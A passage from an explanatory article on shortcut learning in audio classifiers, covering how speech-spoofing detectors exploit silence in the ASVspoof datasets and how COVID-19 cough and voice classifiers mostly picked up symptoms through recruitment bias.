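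The content of the silence is a more defensible cue than its duration, but a detector can also learn details of silence that belong only to its training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained SENet on the 2019 data and tested it on the 2015 evaluation set, its EER was 45.1%. When they set the silence to zero in training and testing, the EER fell to 13.2%. The silence content that had helped SENet on the 2019 data was misleading on the 2015 recordings. LCNN's EER fell by less than a percentage point, and AASIST's stayed at about 2%.

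### The hidden subsets of 2021

The organisers of the 2021 competition removed the non-speech segments from some evaluation recordings and mixed these files in with the rest without telling the teams. The results on these files did not count towards the ranking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the leading systems for logical access and deepfakes had EERs below 10% on comparable recordings with non-speech and above 20% on those with it removed. Performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, as expected from the differences in duration.

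Liu and colleagues then removed non-speech from different places and tested the official baselines. RawNet2 gave these EERs:

| Non-speech removed | Logical access | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Between words | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| At both ends | 35.0% | 32.3% |
| Everywhere | 38.0% | 34.7% |

Removing pauses between words is a control because it uses the same software and creates more joins in the speech. RawNet2 did slightly better afterwards, so the editing itself is unlikely to have caused the errors. Unfamiliarity with trimmed speech does not explain much either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the 2021 logical access data, AASIST's EER rose from 7.5% to 28.7% when they cut the silence from the test recordings. Retraining it without silence lowered the EER only to 27.7%.

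Systems also did worse on the replay task's hidden subset, which had the non-speech segments removed. The best baseline's EER rose from 30.0% to 36.7%. Duration should not help detect replays, because replaying a recording does not change its length. Liu and colleagues consider the content of the non-speech segments a possibly legitimate cue for this task, because replaying a recording can alter its background noise.

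Newer detectors reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2023) tested a detector built on a large pretrained speech model and trained on the 2019 data. The detector's EER was 0.2% on the 2019 evaluation set, 7.4% on the same set after trimming, and 15.6% on the hidden logical access subset. Researchers still use the hidden subsets for this purpose, including in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026), where the detectors were trained on data from the later ASVspoof 5.

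Silence may also cause false alarms. The 2021 deepfake data includes bona fide speech from two other collections, made for voice conversion competitions in 2018 and 2020. With the same spoofed speech each time, the winning system had an EER of 0.6% when the bona fide speech came from the 2019 data, but 23.4% and 17.0% when it came from the 2018 and 2020 collections. Liu and colleagues could separate the 2019 bona fide recordings from the 2018 ones with an EER of 11.9% using only the proportion of non-speech. They suspect that the detectors had partly learned to treat the 2019 pattern of silence as a sign of a real person. The collections also differ in their speakers and recording conditions, so silence may not explain the whole gap. A detector that relied on this pattern would tend to reject real people whose recordings had been trimmed.

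## Testing and repairing spoofing detectors after the silence finding

By 2021 researchers knew that silence separated genuine from spoofed speech in the ASVspoof data. They did not know how readily detectors would exploit other differences between the two classes, or whether detectors built on large pretrained speech models would depend less on silence. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, began by planting cues.

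### Planted cues

Shim and colleagues altered the recordings of only one class in the 2019 logical access data, for instance by compressing them as MP3 files. Compression then predicted the label, although it has nothing to do with whether a person is speaking.

The experimenters could plant the cue in either the genuine or the spoofed recordings in the training set, and likewise in the test set, giving four combinations. A detector that has learned the cue does better when the cue marks the same class in both sets and worse when the class changes. The table gives EERs for a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical classifier whose EER on the unaltered data was 7.92%.

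| Class with the cue in training | Class with the cue in the test | MP3 compression | White noise | Blanked non-speech | Changed loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.40% | 7.61% |
| Spoofed | Spoofed | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.57% | 7.83% |
| Genuine | Spoofed | 99.99% | 99.98% | 81.67% | 8.44% |
| Spoofed | Genuine | 97.85% | 99.99% | 90.53% | 9.00% |

An EER near 100% means the detector still separates the two classes almost perfectly but reverses them. A detector that could not tell the classes apart in MP3 files would have an EER near 50%. Loudness had little effect, perhaps because each altered recording received a random level from a wide range, making it a weak cue.

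Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks but reported identical EERs for both, probably because of a copying error. A follow-up by Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, gives separate figures for AASIST, a network that takes the raw waveform as input. They trained it with RawBoost, which randomly distorts the training recordings. With mild telephone-style compression as the cue, switching sides raised the GMM's EER to about 80%, while AASIST's stayed around 2%. AASIST's EER rose to 36% with MP3 compression and was still above 99.8% with white noise. Random distortion in training therefore protected the network from some cues but hardly from others.

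The follow-up also made the same change to both classes, but only in the test set. The change then doesn't indicate the label, so any loss of accuracy comes from unfamiliar audio. MP3 compression of the whole test set raised the GMM's EER to 44.8%, which is nearly chance. A large rise in error therefore doesn't prove that a detector uses a shortcut. AASIST's EER in the same test was only 3.7%, so unfamiliarity can't explain much of the 36% it reached when the cue moved to the other class.

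Planted cues are stronger than most natural ones, because every recording in one class has them. These experiments establish that detectors can learn a shortcut, but not that they learned one from the original data. To examine the original data, Sahidullah and colleagues fitted a regression to the detectors' scores on unaltered recordings:

score = μ + d·y + β·ℓ + speaker effect + attack effect + error

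Here y is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for spoofed speech. The variable ℓ measures how strongly a recording's proportion of non-speech suggests that it is genuine, based on the training data. For AASIST, the coefficient β was 3.89 among genuine recordings and −1.49 among spoofed ones. When the estimated noise level replaced non-speech, both coefficients were between −0.2 and 0, so the scores were much more closely related to non-speech than to noise. The negative coefficient for non-speech is puzzling, because if the detector simply gave higher scores to recordings with long pauses, spoofed recordings with such pauses should have scored higher, not lower.

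### A causal diagram

A regression cannot separate a cue from everything that varies with it. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, therefore started from a diagram of what causes what. A mechanism, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system, produces the speech, and three kinds of factor shape the recording:

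| Factor | Symbol | Example | Caused by the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis traces | Z | Errors of phase left by a vocoder, the component that generates the waveform | Yes, and inherent in the method |
| Pipeline artefacts | C_d | Missing silence, or a fixed peak level | Yes, but a developer could easily change them |
| Channel effects | C_i | A telephone codec | No |

In the diagram, arrows run from all three factors to the recording, from the recording to the detector's internal representation of it, Ẑ, and from there to the answer. An ideal detector would respond only to Z. According to Rubio and colleagues, a detector has a shortcut when two conditions hold:

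1. In the training data, the pipeline artefact is statistically associated with the label. In symbols, C_d and the label S are not independent.
2. The representation carries information about the artefact beyond what the synthesis traces already provide. In symbols, Ẑ and C_d are not independent given Z.

Domain shift (also called distribution shift) most often comes from a change in the channel, and it harms almost any detector. For example, a detector that relies on vocoder traces may fail on telephone calls because the codec hides them, even though it was using the right evidence. A detector that relies on silence will fail on a spoof with natural pauses even if the channel is perfect. Training on more varied channels should help with the telephone problem, but it would not remove the link between silence and label.

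The diagram also suggests a test for the second condition. An investigator changes the suspected artefact in finished recordings, leaves the synthesis traces alone, and checks whether the detector does worse. Non-speech segments suit this test because they can be edited without changing the speech. Results from filtering are harder to interpret. When Rubio and colleagues removed everything below 2 kHz from both classes, all their detectors did much worse, and they concluded that the filter had probably hidden real synthesis traces.

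They assume that non-speech contains few such traces. That assumption is reasonable for many text-to-speech systems but not for every attack, since Zhang and colleagues could detect one voice conversion system fairly well from its silences alone. If a synthesiser always leaves the wrong kind of hiss between words, that hiss arguably belongs under Z. Whether a property is a synthesis trace or a pipeline artefact depends on whether a developer could change it without changing the method, which can't be determined from the recordings.

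GSM, an old mobile-phone codec, raised the detection cost of two detectors by similar proportions, 0.81 and 0.68 times the baseline, although their training had differed greatly. Changes to non-speech, by contrast, affected the two detectors very differently. Rubio and colleagues treat a similar loss across detectors as a sign of domain shift, and a loss that depends on the training data as a sign of a shortcut. This is a useful guide but not a strict rule, because training can also make one detector more robust to a channel than another.

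### ASVspoof 5

Researchers can check the first condition without running a detector. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording and compared their distributions in genuine and spoofed speech. In the 2019 data, properties of non-speech differed strongly between the two classes in both the training and evaluation sets. In the evaluation set of ASVspoof 5, the fifth edition of the challenge, this difference almost disappeared.

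The organisers had changed the source of the recordings. Earlier editions used studio-quality speech from about 100 people. The new database has about 2,000 speakers in varied acoustic conditions, as Wang, Delgado and colleagues report in *ASVspoof 5* (2026). Its genuine speech comes from MLS English, a large public collection. According to the challenge's summary paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), one group of contributors made the spoofs for the training set, another made those for the development and evaluation sets, and no speaker appears in more than one of the three sets.

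Varied sources alone would not have equalised the silence, but the organisers also trimmed non-speech from the evaluation recordings and normalised their energy to counter shortcuts. Rubio and colleagues found that the training recordings still differed in non-speech and energy, because the organisers applied these corrections only to the evaluation protocol.

This arrangement makes benchmark scores less likely to be inflated, because a detector that learns the silence cue in training gets little help from it in evaluation. But a developer who trains on the same data to build a product may well end up with a detector that uses silence. When Rubio and colleagues added the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 training data, the difference in non-speech between the two classes grew.

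### A sixty-fold increase

To measure how much their detectors used non-speech, Rubio and colleagues combined XLS-R, a network with 300 million parameters pretrained on unlabelled speech, with a smaller classifier. They scored each detector by its detection cost, which adds up accepted spoofs and rejected genuine speakers, weighted by the assumed harm of each kind of error. Their measure of sensitivity is the relative increase in that cost:

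δ = (cost on altered recordings − cost on unaltered recordings) / (cost on unaltered recordings)

The next table shows one of their non-speech interventions on the 2019 evaluation set. All four detectors use XLS-R, fine-tuned for the task. "With trimming" means the training recordings went through a series of random changes, including the removal of non-speech. The resulting costs, in parentheses, are calculated from the baseline and δ and are approximate because the baselines are rounded.

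| Training data | Trimming | Baseline cost | δ, spoofed recordings altered | δ, both classes altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No | 0.004 | +65.95 (0.27) | +65.29 (0.27) |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | No | 0.006 | +18.83 (0.12) | +18.39 (0.12) |
| 2019 | Yes | 0.203 | +0.42 (0.29) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | Yes | 0.261 | −0.27 (0.19) | +2.47 (0.91) |

The first detector's cost rose by more than 60 times its baseline, but that baseline was tiny. A 0.1 rise in cost gives a δ of 25 when the baseline is 0.004 and only about 0.5 when it is 0.203. Rubio and colleagues report the baseline costs because near-zero baselines can produce large relative values.

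After the intervention on spoofed recordings, the detector whose cost rose sixty-fold had a cost of about 0.27, and the one trained on the same data with trimming had a cost of about 0.29. The first detector had lost its advantage, but it had not become worse than the second. The size of its loss is still good evidence that it had relied on non-speech.

The small baseline also affects the comparison between datasets. For the first detector, δ fell from +66 on the 2019 data to +0.67 on the 2021 evaluation data, mostly because the rise in cost was divided by a larger baseline, 0.302. The cost itself rose by about 0.20 on the 2021 data, compared with about 0.26 on the 2019 data. Rubio and colleagues attribute the drop in δ mainly to how the organisers had handled non-speech in the 2021 data.

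Two features of the test could exaggerate the losses. Rubio and colleagues kept the decision threshold that was best for unaltered recordings, so a new threshold might remove some errors. Their detectors also analyse only about four seconds of audio, so non-speech added at the start could push the speech out of that window. Non-speech added at the end largely avoids this problem, but it still raised the first detector's cost by about 44 times the baseline.

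### More data, or trimmed data

Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data did not eliminate the dependence on non-speech. The cost still rose by about 0.11, almost 19 times the baseline. That was less than half the absolute rise without the extra data, so the new recordings may have helped somewhat. Rubio and colleagues conclude that enlarging a dataset isn't enough if the new data has the same bias.

Training with trimming worked much better on the 2019 data. When Rubio and colleagues altered both classes, the cost fell slightly. When they altered only the spoofed recordings, it rose by about 0.09, compared with 0.26 without trimming. For the detector trained on both datasets, however, the cost rose from 0.261 to about 0.91 when both classes were altered, so their description of the detectors trained with trimming as fully decoupled from the artefact is too strong for this one. It made fewer errors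 when only the spoofed recordings had the added non-speech, so it may have learned to treat added non-speech as a sign of spoofing.

The repair reduced accuracy. On unaltered 2019 recordings, the cost rose from 0.004 for the detector trained without trimming to 0.203 for the one trained with it, about 50 times as much. On the 2021 data, it rose from 0.302 to 0.442. Some of the accuracy lost on the 2019 data had come from the silence rather than from an ability to detect synthetic speech. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was due to trimming, because the same training procedure also added room echoes, background noise, simulated codecs and gaps, and filled out short recordings in a different way. Any of these changes could have lowered accuracy, and some could have contributed to the repair.

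### Twelve layers, with and without silence

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, isolated the effect of trimming. They used WavLM Base, a pretrained speech network with 12 layers, and kept it frozen, which means that training left its internal settings unchanged. For each layer, they trained a small classifier on the layer's output. They trained on the 2019 data with or without the leading and trailing silence, and tested every classifier on both kinds of recording. These are the EERs on the 2019 evaluation set for one version of the fourth layer:

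| Training audio | Test audio with silence | Trimmed test audio |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming silence from only the test audio raised the EER of classifiers trained with silence by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points across all layers and two ways of summarising each layer's output. The increase was smallest for the fourth layer and largest for the first. For classifiers trained on trimmed audio, trimming the test audio changed the EER by at most 4.1 points. Damage to the recordings from trimming therefore cannot by itself explain the increase, since classifiers trained without silence did much better on the same trimmed files.

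The classifier trained on trimmed audio had an EER of 5.37% even when the test recordings kept their silence (lower left in the table). It gained little from the silence because it had not learned to use it. For this layer, the repair raised the EER on the benchmark by about four percentage points, a much smaller change than the fifty-fold rise in cost that Rubio and colleagues found with their broader set of changes.

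Elabid and Arar tested whether the frozen network had discarded the silence before the classifier received it. They predicted the length of the leading silence from each layer's output and could account for about 74% of its variation at every layer, so information about silence was available even to the classifiers that hardly used it. This matters for the second condition in the causal diagram, because a representation can carry a cue without the final answer depending on it. Investigators still need to change the cue and check whether the answers change.

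Trimming also shortens recordings, and many systems pad short recordings with zeros to a fixed length. The first stage of WavLM Base normalises each channel using the whole input, so the added zeros change the network's output even for the part that contains speech. At the fourth layer, padding changed the output by 31% of its average size for untrimmed recordings and 44% for trimmed ones. Elabid and Arar therefore fed every recording to the network at its own length, so that differences in padding would not affect the comparison between trimmed and untrimmed audio.

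The shortcut also affects how well suited different layers appear to be to detecting spoofs. When silence was trimmed from both the training and test audio, layer 1 fell from sixth place to twelfth and layer 2 from fifth to tenth. Layer 5 remained the best, although layer 6 usually overtook it with stricter trimming. Stricter trimming may remove quiet speech as well as silence, so it doesn't necessarily give a more accurate ranking. But the usual trimming leaves some silence behind, and a classifier given only measurements of that silence still had an EER of about 32% to 36%.

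### Failures on real-world recordings

Detectors that do well on the 2019 data often fail on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. Silence is an obvious possible cause, because the difference in leading silence between genuine and spoofed recordings is reversed there. The median leading silence in the 2019 evaluation set was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for spoofed ones. In In-the-Wild, it was 0.00 seconds for genuine and 0.24 seconds for spoofed. When Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on measurements of silence in the 2019 data alone, its EER on In-the-Wild was between 49% and 58%.

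Trimming the In-the-Wild recordings changed the EER of WavLM classifiers trained with silence by at most 1.1 points, which suggests that this reversal was not the main reason they failed. Training on trimmed audio helped more, but the effect depended on the layer. In layers 3 to 5, accuracy clearly improved only when the test recordings were trimmed as well. In layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed audio lowered the EER by 2.5 to 5.4 points even on untrimmed recordings. In the last two layers, trimming both the training and test audio hardly changed accuracy.

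For the fourth-layer classifier in the table above, removing silence from both training and testing lowered the EER on In-the-Wild from 18.3% to 15.1%. The gap between the benchmark and In-the-Wild shrank from 16.8 points to 9.1, but more than half of that reduction came from higher error on the benchmark. Silence therefore accounts for a good part of the benchmark's over-optimistic results, but only a small part of the errors on real-world recordings. The 3.2-point improvement is also uncertain, because In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class and the statistical interval for this layer includes zero.

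Some silence remained after trimming, but it probably does not explain most of the other errors. The trimmed classifier that performed best on the development data had an EER of 16.4% to 16.7% on In-the-Wild at all three trimming thresholds, even though the strictest threshold removed much more audio. Trimming left the pauses between words in place, so these experiments provide less evidence about their effect.

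Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, looked for silence in the activity of individual artificial neurons. They measured how broadly each neuron in two pretrained networks, XLS-R and HuBERT, responded to genuine and to spoofed speech. The differences, one for each neuron, form a vector that separates the classes. They constructed another vector from the difference between silent and speaking frames, and calculated how much the two overlap. In the simplest case, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle θ between them:

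E = cos² θ

An overlap of 100% would mean that the network separates spoofed from genuine speech exactly as it separates silence from speech, and 0% would mean that the two differences are unrelated. In the frozen networks, the overlap was 13% to 14% on the 2019 evaluation set and 0.3% to 0.5% on In-the-Wild.

This small share supports the view that silence is not a general sign of fake speech, but it is weaker evidence about why detectors fail. The overlap on In-the-Wild describes how genuine and fake recordings differ there, whereas a detector trained on the 2019 data may still respond to silence when it is no longer useful. Results after further training suggest that some networks may do this. When Xiao and colleagues trained XLS-R on the 2019 data, the overlap on In-the-Wild rose to 9.9%, while for HuBERT it rose only to 1.6%. Neither figure measures how many errors silence caused, because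 an overlap can also come from another property that varies with silence.

Training on ASVspoof 5 instead raised the overlap much less. For XLS-R, the overlap was 1.5% on In-the-Wild and 18.6% on the 2019 evaluation set, compared with 30.0% on the latter after training on the 2019 data. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the ASVspoof 5 recordings. Their result fits the smaller absolute loss that Rubio and colleagues measured after adding ASVspoof 5 data, even though the two classes in that data still differ in silence. But a version of XLS-R trained further on a large and varied collection of fake speech still had an overlap of 22.1% on the 2019 evaluation set, compared with 14.1% for the frozen network. Varied data reduced most of the other dependencies that Xiao and colleagues measured more than it reduced this one.

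Other evidence also suggests that detectors fail for reasons besides silence. XLS-R trained on the 2019 data had an EER of 0.25% on the 2019 evaluation set and 18.0% on ASVspoof 5. Training on the more varied ASVspoof 5 data lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 to 5.7% but raised it to 15.8% on the older, supposedly easier 2019 set. Unfamiliar synthesis methods and recording conditions could both contribute to these errors.

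Voice identity is another possible shortcut. Text-to-speech systems often produce a characteristic voice, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) presents evidence that detectors can learn to recognise that voice instead of signs of synthesis. Trimming silence would not remove this cue, because it is present throughout the synthetic speech.

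## COVID-19 cough and voice classifiers that detect who was recruited

The silence cue in spoofing data came from how people prepared the recordings, but an equally strong cue in COVID-19 recordings came from how people joined the study. During the pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect infection from a cough, a breath or a sentence recorded on a phone, which would have made testing almost free. By July 2022, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, had counted 93 papers with evidence for the idea. Of these, 75 reported a ROC-AUC or F-score above 0.75, and 44 above 0.90.

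### Coughs from volunteers

A prominent MIT study, *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020), collected coughs through a public website in April and May 2020. Volunteers recorded themselves and reported whether they had COVID-19, based on an official test, a doctor's diagnosis or their own judgement. The team trained a network on coughs from 4,256 people and tested it on 1,064 others. Its ROC-AUC was 0.97 for people who reported an official test. Among people without symptoms, it detected every infection and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the uninfected.

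The same paper reports that the team's earlier models could accurately predict a person's gender and mother tongue from one cough. Infection rates differ between countries, so a classifier might gain accuracy on a worldwide collection by detecting language. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, say it is unclear whether the team kept everyone without symptoms out of the training data. They also criticise an early study by Brown and colleagues, which reported a ROC-AUC of 0.80, for taking its uninfected volunteers from countries with few infections.

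In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how well such a classifier would work in realistic conditions. More than 36,000 people had submitted recordings of their coughs, breathing and speech through the team's phone app. The team selected 2,478 English speakers who had reported a recent test result, and kept each person's recordings on one side of the train-test split. On a test set of 100 infected and 100 uninfected people with similar ages and genders, their network's ROC-AUC was 0.71.

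They then deliberately put common flaws back into the data. When most of the uninfected people were women, the network detected only 23% of infected women, because it tended to label women as uninfected. When most of the infected people were Italian speakers, it labelled almost every uninfected Italian speaker as infected. As with the cues planted in spoofing data, these results don't show what earlier networks had learned.

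Han and colleagues did not balance symptoms between infected and uninfected people. Symptoms were reported by 84% of the infected and 49% of the uninfected. A yes-or-no question about symptoms would therefore have a sensitivity of 84% (the share of infected people it flags) and a specificity of 51% (the share of uninfected people it clears). The ROC-AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of the two, in this case 0.675, which isn't far below the network's 0.71.

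A competition that used recordings from the same app had a cruder cue. Coppock, Akman and colleagues (2023), in *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*, report that every recording with a sampling rate below 12 kHz came from an infected person. Early versions of the app accepted low sampling rates, and the "negative" option in its survey was so unclear that the organisers used no recordings from uninfected people in that period. Most teams' systems labelled all the low-rate recordings as infected. Without these recordings in the test set, the baseline's average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 73.8% to 68.6% for coughs, and from 72.1% to 70.9% for speech. The drop alone does not prove that the systems used the sampling rate, because removing any group of easy cases would lower a score, but few other explanations fit as well.

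### The British study

In 2021 the UK Health Security Agency set up a study to check the early claims. It collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for the virus in a PCR test. The test results came from official records, not from volunteers' own reports. Each person coughed once, coughed three times, breathed out sharply three times, and read out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

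Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance, including the choice of test sets, which made it harder to pick a favourable test afterwards. They trained three kinds of classifier. The best was a transformer, a type of neural network, which other researchers had pretrained on a large body of unlabelled audio. These are its ROC-AUCs:

| Recording | Random split | Designed test | Matched test |
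|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

The random split produced a score similar to those in earlier papers. The designed test, which was meant to be harder, included people from places, first-language groups and ethnic groups that the team had left out of training, and extra people of unusual types, such as older infected people. The matched test contained equal numbers of infected and uninfected people with the same ages, genders and main symptoms.

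The same trained classifier produced the last two columns, so differences in training cannot explain the fall from 0.800 to 0.619. Its ROC-AUC on people who joined after November 2021 was 0.818, but fell to 0.621 when the team matched them too. Testing on new places, languages and dates had not revealed the problem, because the confounder was present throughout the collected data.

### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

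Volunteers came from two sources. NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people with symptoms, and at first the study invited only those who tested positive. The other source, REACT, was a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Up to November 2021, Pigoli and colleagues counted 13,997 volunteers from Test and Trace, of whom 13,035 were infected, and 23,021 from REACT, of whom 164 were infected. Guessing whether a volunteer was infected from the source alone would have been right for 97% of them.

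This produced recruitment bias in several steps:

1. Infection causes symptoms, so the two go together in any population.
2. People with symptoms sought a test, and those who tested positive were more likely to join the study.
3. Most uninfected volunteers came from the survey, which had selected them whether or not they had symptoms.
4. Symptoms therefore predicted infection better among the volunteers than among the public.
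5. A random split gave the training and test sets the same imbalance, so a classifier that detected symptoms would seem to detect the virus.

Statisticians call enrolment a "collider" because both infection and symptoms affect whether someone enrols. Studying only the people who enrolled adds to the association between infection and symptoms that the disease itself creates.

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between symptoms and infection among their volunteers. They calculated a correlation of 0.15 for a hypothetical general population in which 2% of people are infected, and 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because a correlation shrinks when one group is rare. With the same symptom rates but half the population infected, the correlation would be about 0.46. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common infection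 is. For a yes-or-no question about symptoms, it was 0.85 among the volunteers and 0.73 in the hypothetical population.

The effect is easy to reproduce with invented counts. Suppose a classifier detects symptoms perfectly, has no other information, and labels everyone with symptoms as infected.

| Group | Infected, symptoms | Infected, no symptoms | Uninfected, symptoms | Uninfected, no symptoms | Right answers |
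|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study volunteers | 950 | 50 | 250 | 750 | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
| General public | 650 | 350 | 200 | 800 | 1,450 of 2,000 (72.5%) |
| Matched volunteers | 250 | 50 | 250 | 50 | 300 of 600 (50%) |

This symptom detector looks like a good COVID-19 test among the volunteers, but it performs worse among the public and no better than chance after matching. Matching also discards 1,400 of the 2,000 volunteers, because most infected people with symptoms have no uninfected counterpart.

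The second row still makes the detector look better than it is, because half of the people in it are infected. If only 2% of 100,000 people were infected, the detector would flag 1,300 infected people and 19,600 uninfected ones, so about 6% of its positive results would be correct.

On the random split, the audio classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.846, almost the same as the 0.85 from a yes-or-no question about symptoms. This doesn't prove that the classifier was detecting symptoms, because two tests can have the same score and make different mistakes. Matching was the way to test whether it was.

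### Building the matched test

To build the matched test, the researchers sorted people into groups that shared all of the following:

- recruitment source
- age, in ten-year bands
- gender
- presence or absence of a cough, a sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all

They then kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group, for a total of 907 infected and 907 uninfected. None of these factors, alone or combined, could then predict infection. A classifier could do better than chance only by using something else, such as a direct effect of the virus on the voice or a confounder not on the list.

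The researchers combined the two matched test sets and calculated a separate ROC-AUC for each of the 88 largest groups. In 84 of them, the result was statistically compatible with 0.62. The classifier's low score therefore seems to reflect a weak ability to separate infected from uninfected people of most kinds, rather than failure in just a few.

A classifier trained on biased data might have ignored a subtle sign of infection because symptoms were easier to use. So the team also trained the transformer on matched data, where symptoms did not help predict infection. Its ROC-AUC on the matched test rose only to 0.635. This is evidence that the original classifier had not missed a strong sign of the virus, but it isn't conclusive because matching had cut the training set from 25,897 people to 5,198.

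### Comparison with a questionnaire

The matched test checks whether the audio contains anything beyond symptoms. A health service would also want to know whether recording people works better than asking them how they feel. To test this, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues selected a sample from their test data to resemble the general public, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. They compared the transformer with a simple classifier that used only answers about symptoms, age, gender, smoking and ethnicity, and with a third classifier that combined those answers with the transformer's output.

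| Information used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Questionnaire | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the audio and was free to analyse. The audio's score was again very close to the 0.73 that a single yes-or-no question about symptoms achieves in such a population. The two scores fell by about the same amount when the researchers moved from their volunteers to a sample meant to resemble the general public.

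Audio did add something, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The combined classifier outperformed the questionnaire classifier by 0.030, a difference far too large to be luck. The gain could be smaller in practice. The questionnaire classifier did not use fever or loss of smell or taste, which volunteers had reported, so some of the gain may have come from audible signs of illness that a fuller questionnaire would have covered. The researchers had also set the ages, genders and symptom rates of this imitation public, but not the recruitment source, so the audio could have contained other traces of how people joined.

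Whether a gain of this size matters depends on the cost of mistakes. The researchers measured a test's benefit in infections prevented. Let π be the share of people infected, R the number of people each of them would otherwise infect, and ε the harm of isolating one person, expressed in infections. If a false negative causes no extra infections, the average benefit per test is:

π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε

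With 2% of people infected and R = 1, a test with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80% prevents about 9 infections per 1,000 tests if ε is 0.02. If ε is 0.2, the same test does net harm equivalent to about 29 extra infections per 1,000 tests. The researchers compared the questionnaire with the combined classifier in this way and found that neither was always better.

They repeated the comparison with the data from Han and colleagues, training their own classifiers on it. On the original test set of 200 people, a questionnaire had a ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for their transformer and 0.66 for the network from Han and colleagues, both using coughs. The questionnaire's lead was larger than in the first comparison, perhaps partly because this questionnaire, unlike the earlier one, included fever and loss of smell or taste. The replication is useful because different people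 collected the data in a different way. However, those volunteers also had unequal rates of symptoms, so the replication doesn't test whether the finding would hold with unbiased recruitment.

### The signal that remained

A ROC-AUC of 0.62 is low but clearly above chance. It could come from an effect of the virus on the voice, or from a confounder the team had not matched, such as an unreported symptom or background noise. In some collections of clinical speech, background noise alone can be enough to predict the diagnosis. The team tried two ways of distinguishing between these explanations.

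In the first, they trained a deliberately weak classifier that could use only 14 broad patterns of variation in the sound, derived from uninfected people. They chose this limit by checking how many patterns a classifier needed to tell coughing from laughing, which they assumed was easier than detecting COVID-19. They reasoned that if the weak classifier labelled somebody correctly, it had probably used a confounder. When they removed those people from the matched test, the transformer's average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 59% to 51%. But a genuine sign of infection might also be simple enough for the weak classifier to use, and the procedure would then remove the people who showed it most clearly.

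The second method used one of the other classifiers, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on the matched test. The team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The ROC-AUC fell only to 0.55, even though every recording now came from someone uninfected. The team attributed the remaining 0.05 above chance to confounding, because its source also occurs in people without the virus. They described both results as inconclusive.

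Pigoli and colleagues trained a classifier on the volunteers' questionnaire answers and other background data, without any audio. Its ROC-AUC was 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on their version of the matched test, where an audio classifier scored 0.60. Matching should have made the background data almost useless, so the 0.59 suggests that some recorded factors outside the matching list still predicted infection. Audible traces of those factors might also explain much of the audio classifier's score.

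### Can matching remove too much?

COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats. If infection changes the voice by causing a sore throat, comparing only people with sore throats removes a real effect of the disease. The matched score of 0.619 therefore doesn't estimate how well the classifier would work in practice. The 0.733 from the sample built to resemble the general public is a better guide, because symptoms occur in that sample at roughly their natural rate.

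Matching also produced a test set in which about 93% of people had symptoms, so the classifier mostly had to tell COVID-19 from other illnesses. This is harder than telling ill people from healthy ones, which explains some of the fall in score. A screening tool would have to do the same in winter, when many people have colds.

However, two matched people who both answer yes when asked about a cough can still cough differently. If the virus produced a distinctive cough, as some early researchers hoped, a classifier could still have used it on the matched test. The results for coughs, 0.56 to 0.58, are good evidence that these classifiers had not learned to detect one.

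Whether symptoms count as an irrelevant cue depends on the use case, as it did for tempo in the dance-style recogniser. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues state that a classifier should detect sounds caused by COVID-19, not merely reflect symptoms that people can report themselves, and make screening more useful. By that standard, their classifier was largely a horse. An audio symptom detector might still be useful where nobody can ask people about their symptoms, or where people have a reason to hide that they are ill. Its developers would then need to test it on people with other infections.

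### COVID-19 and tuberculosis studies since 2025

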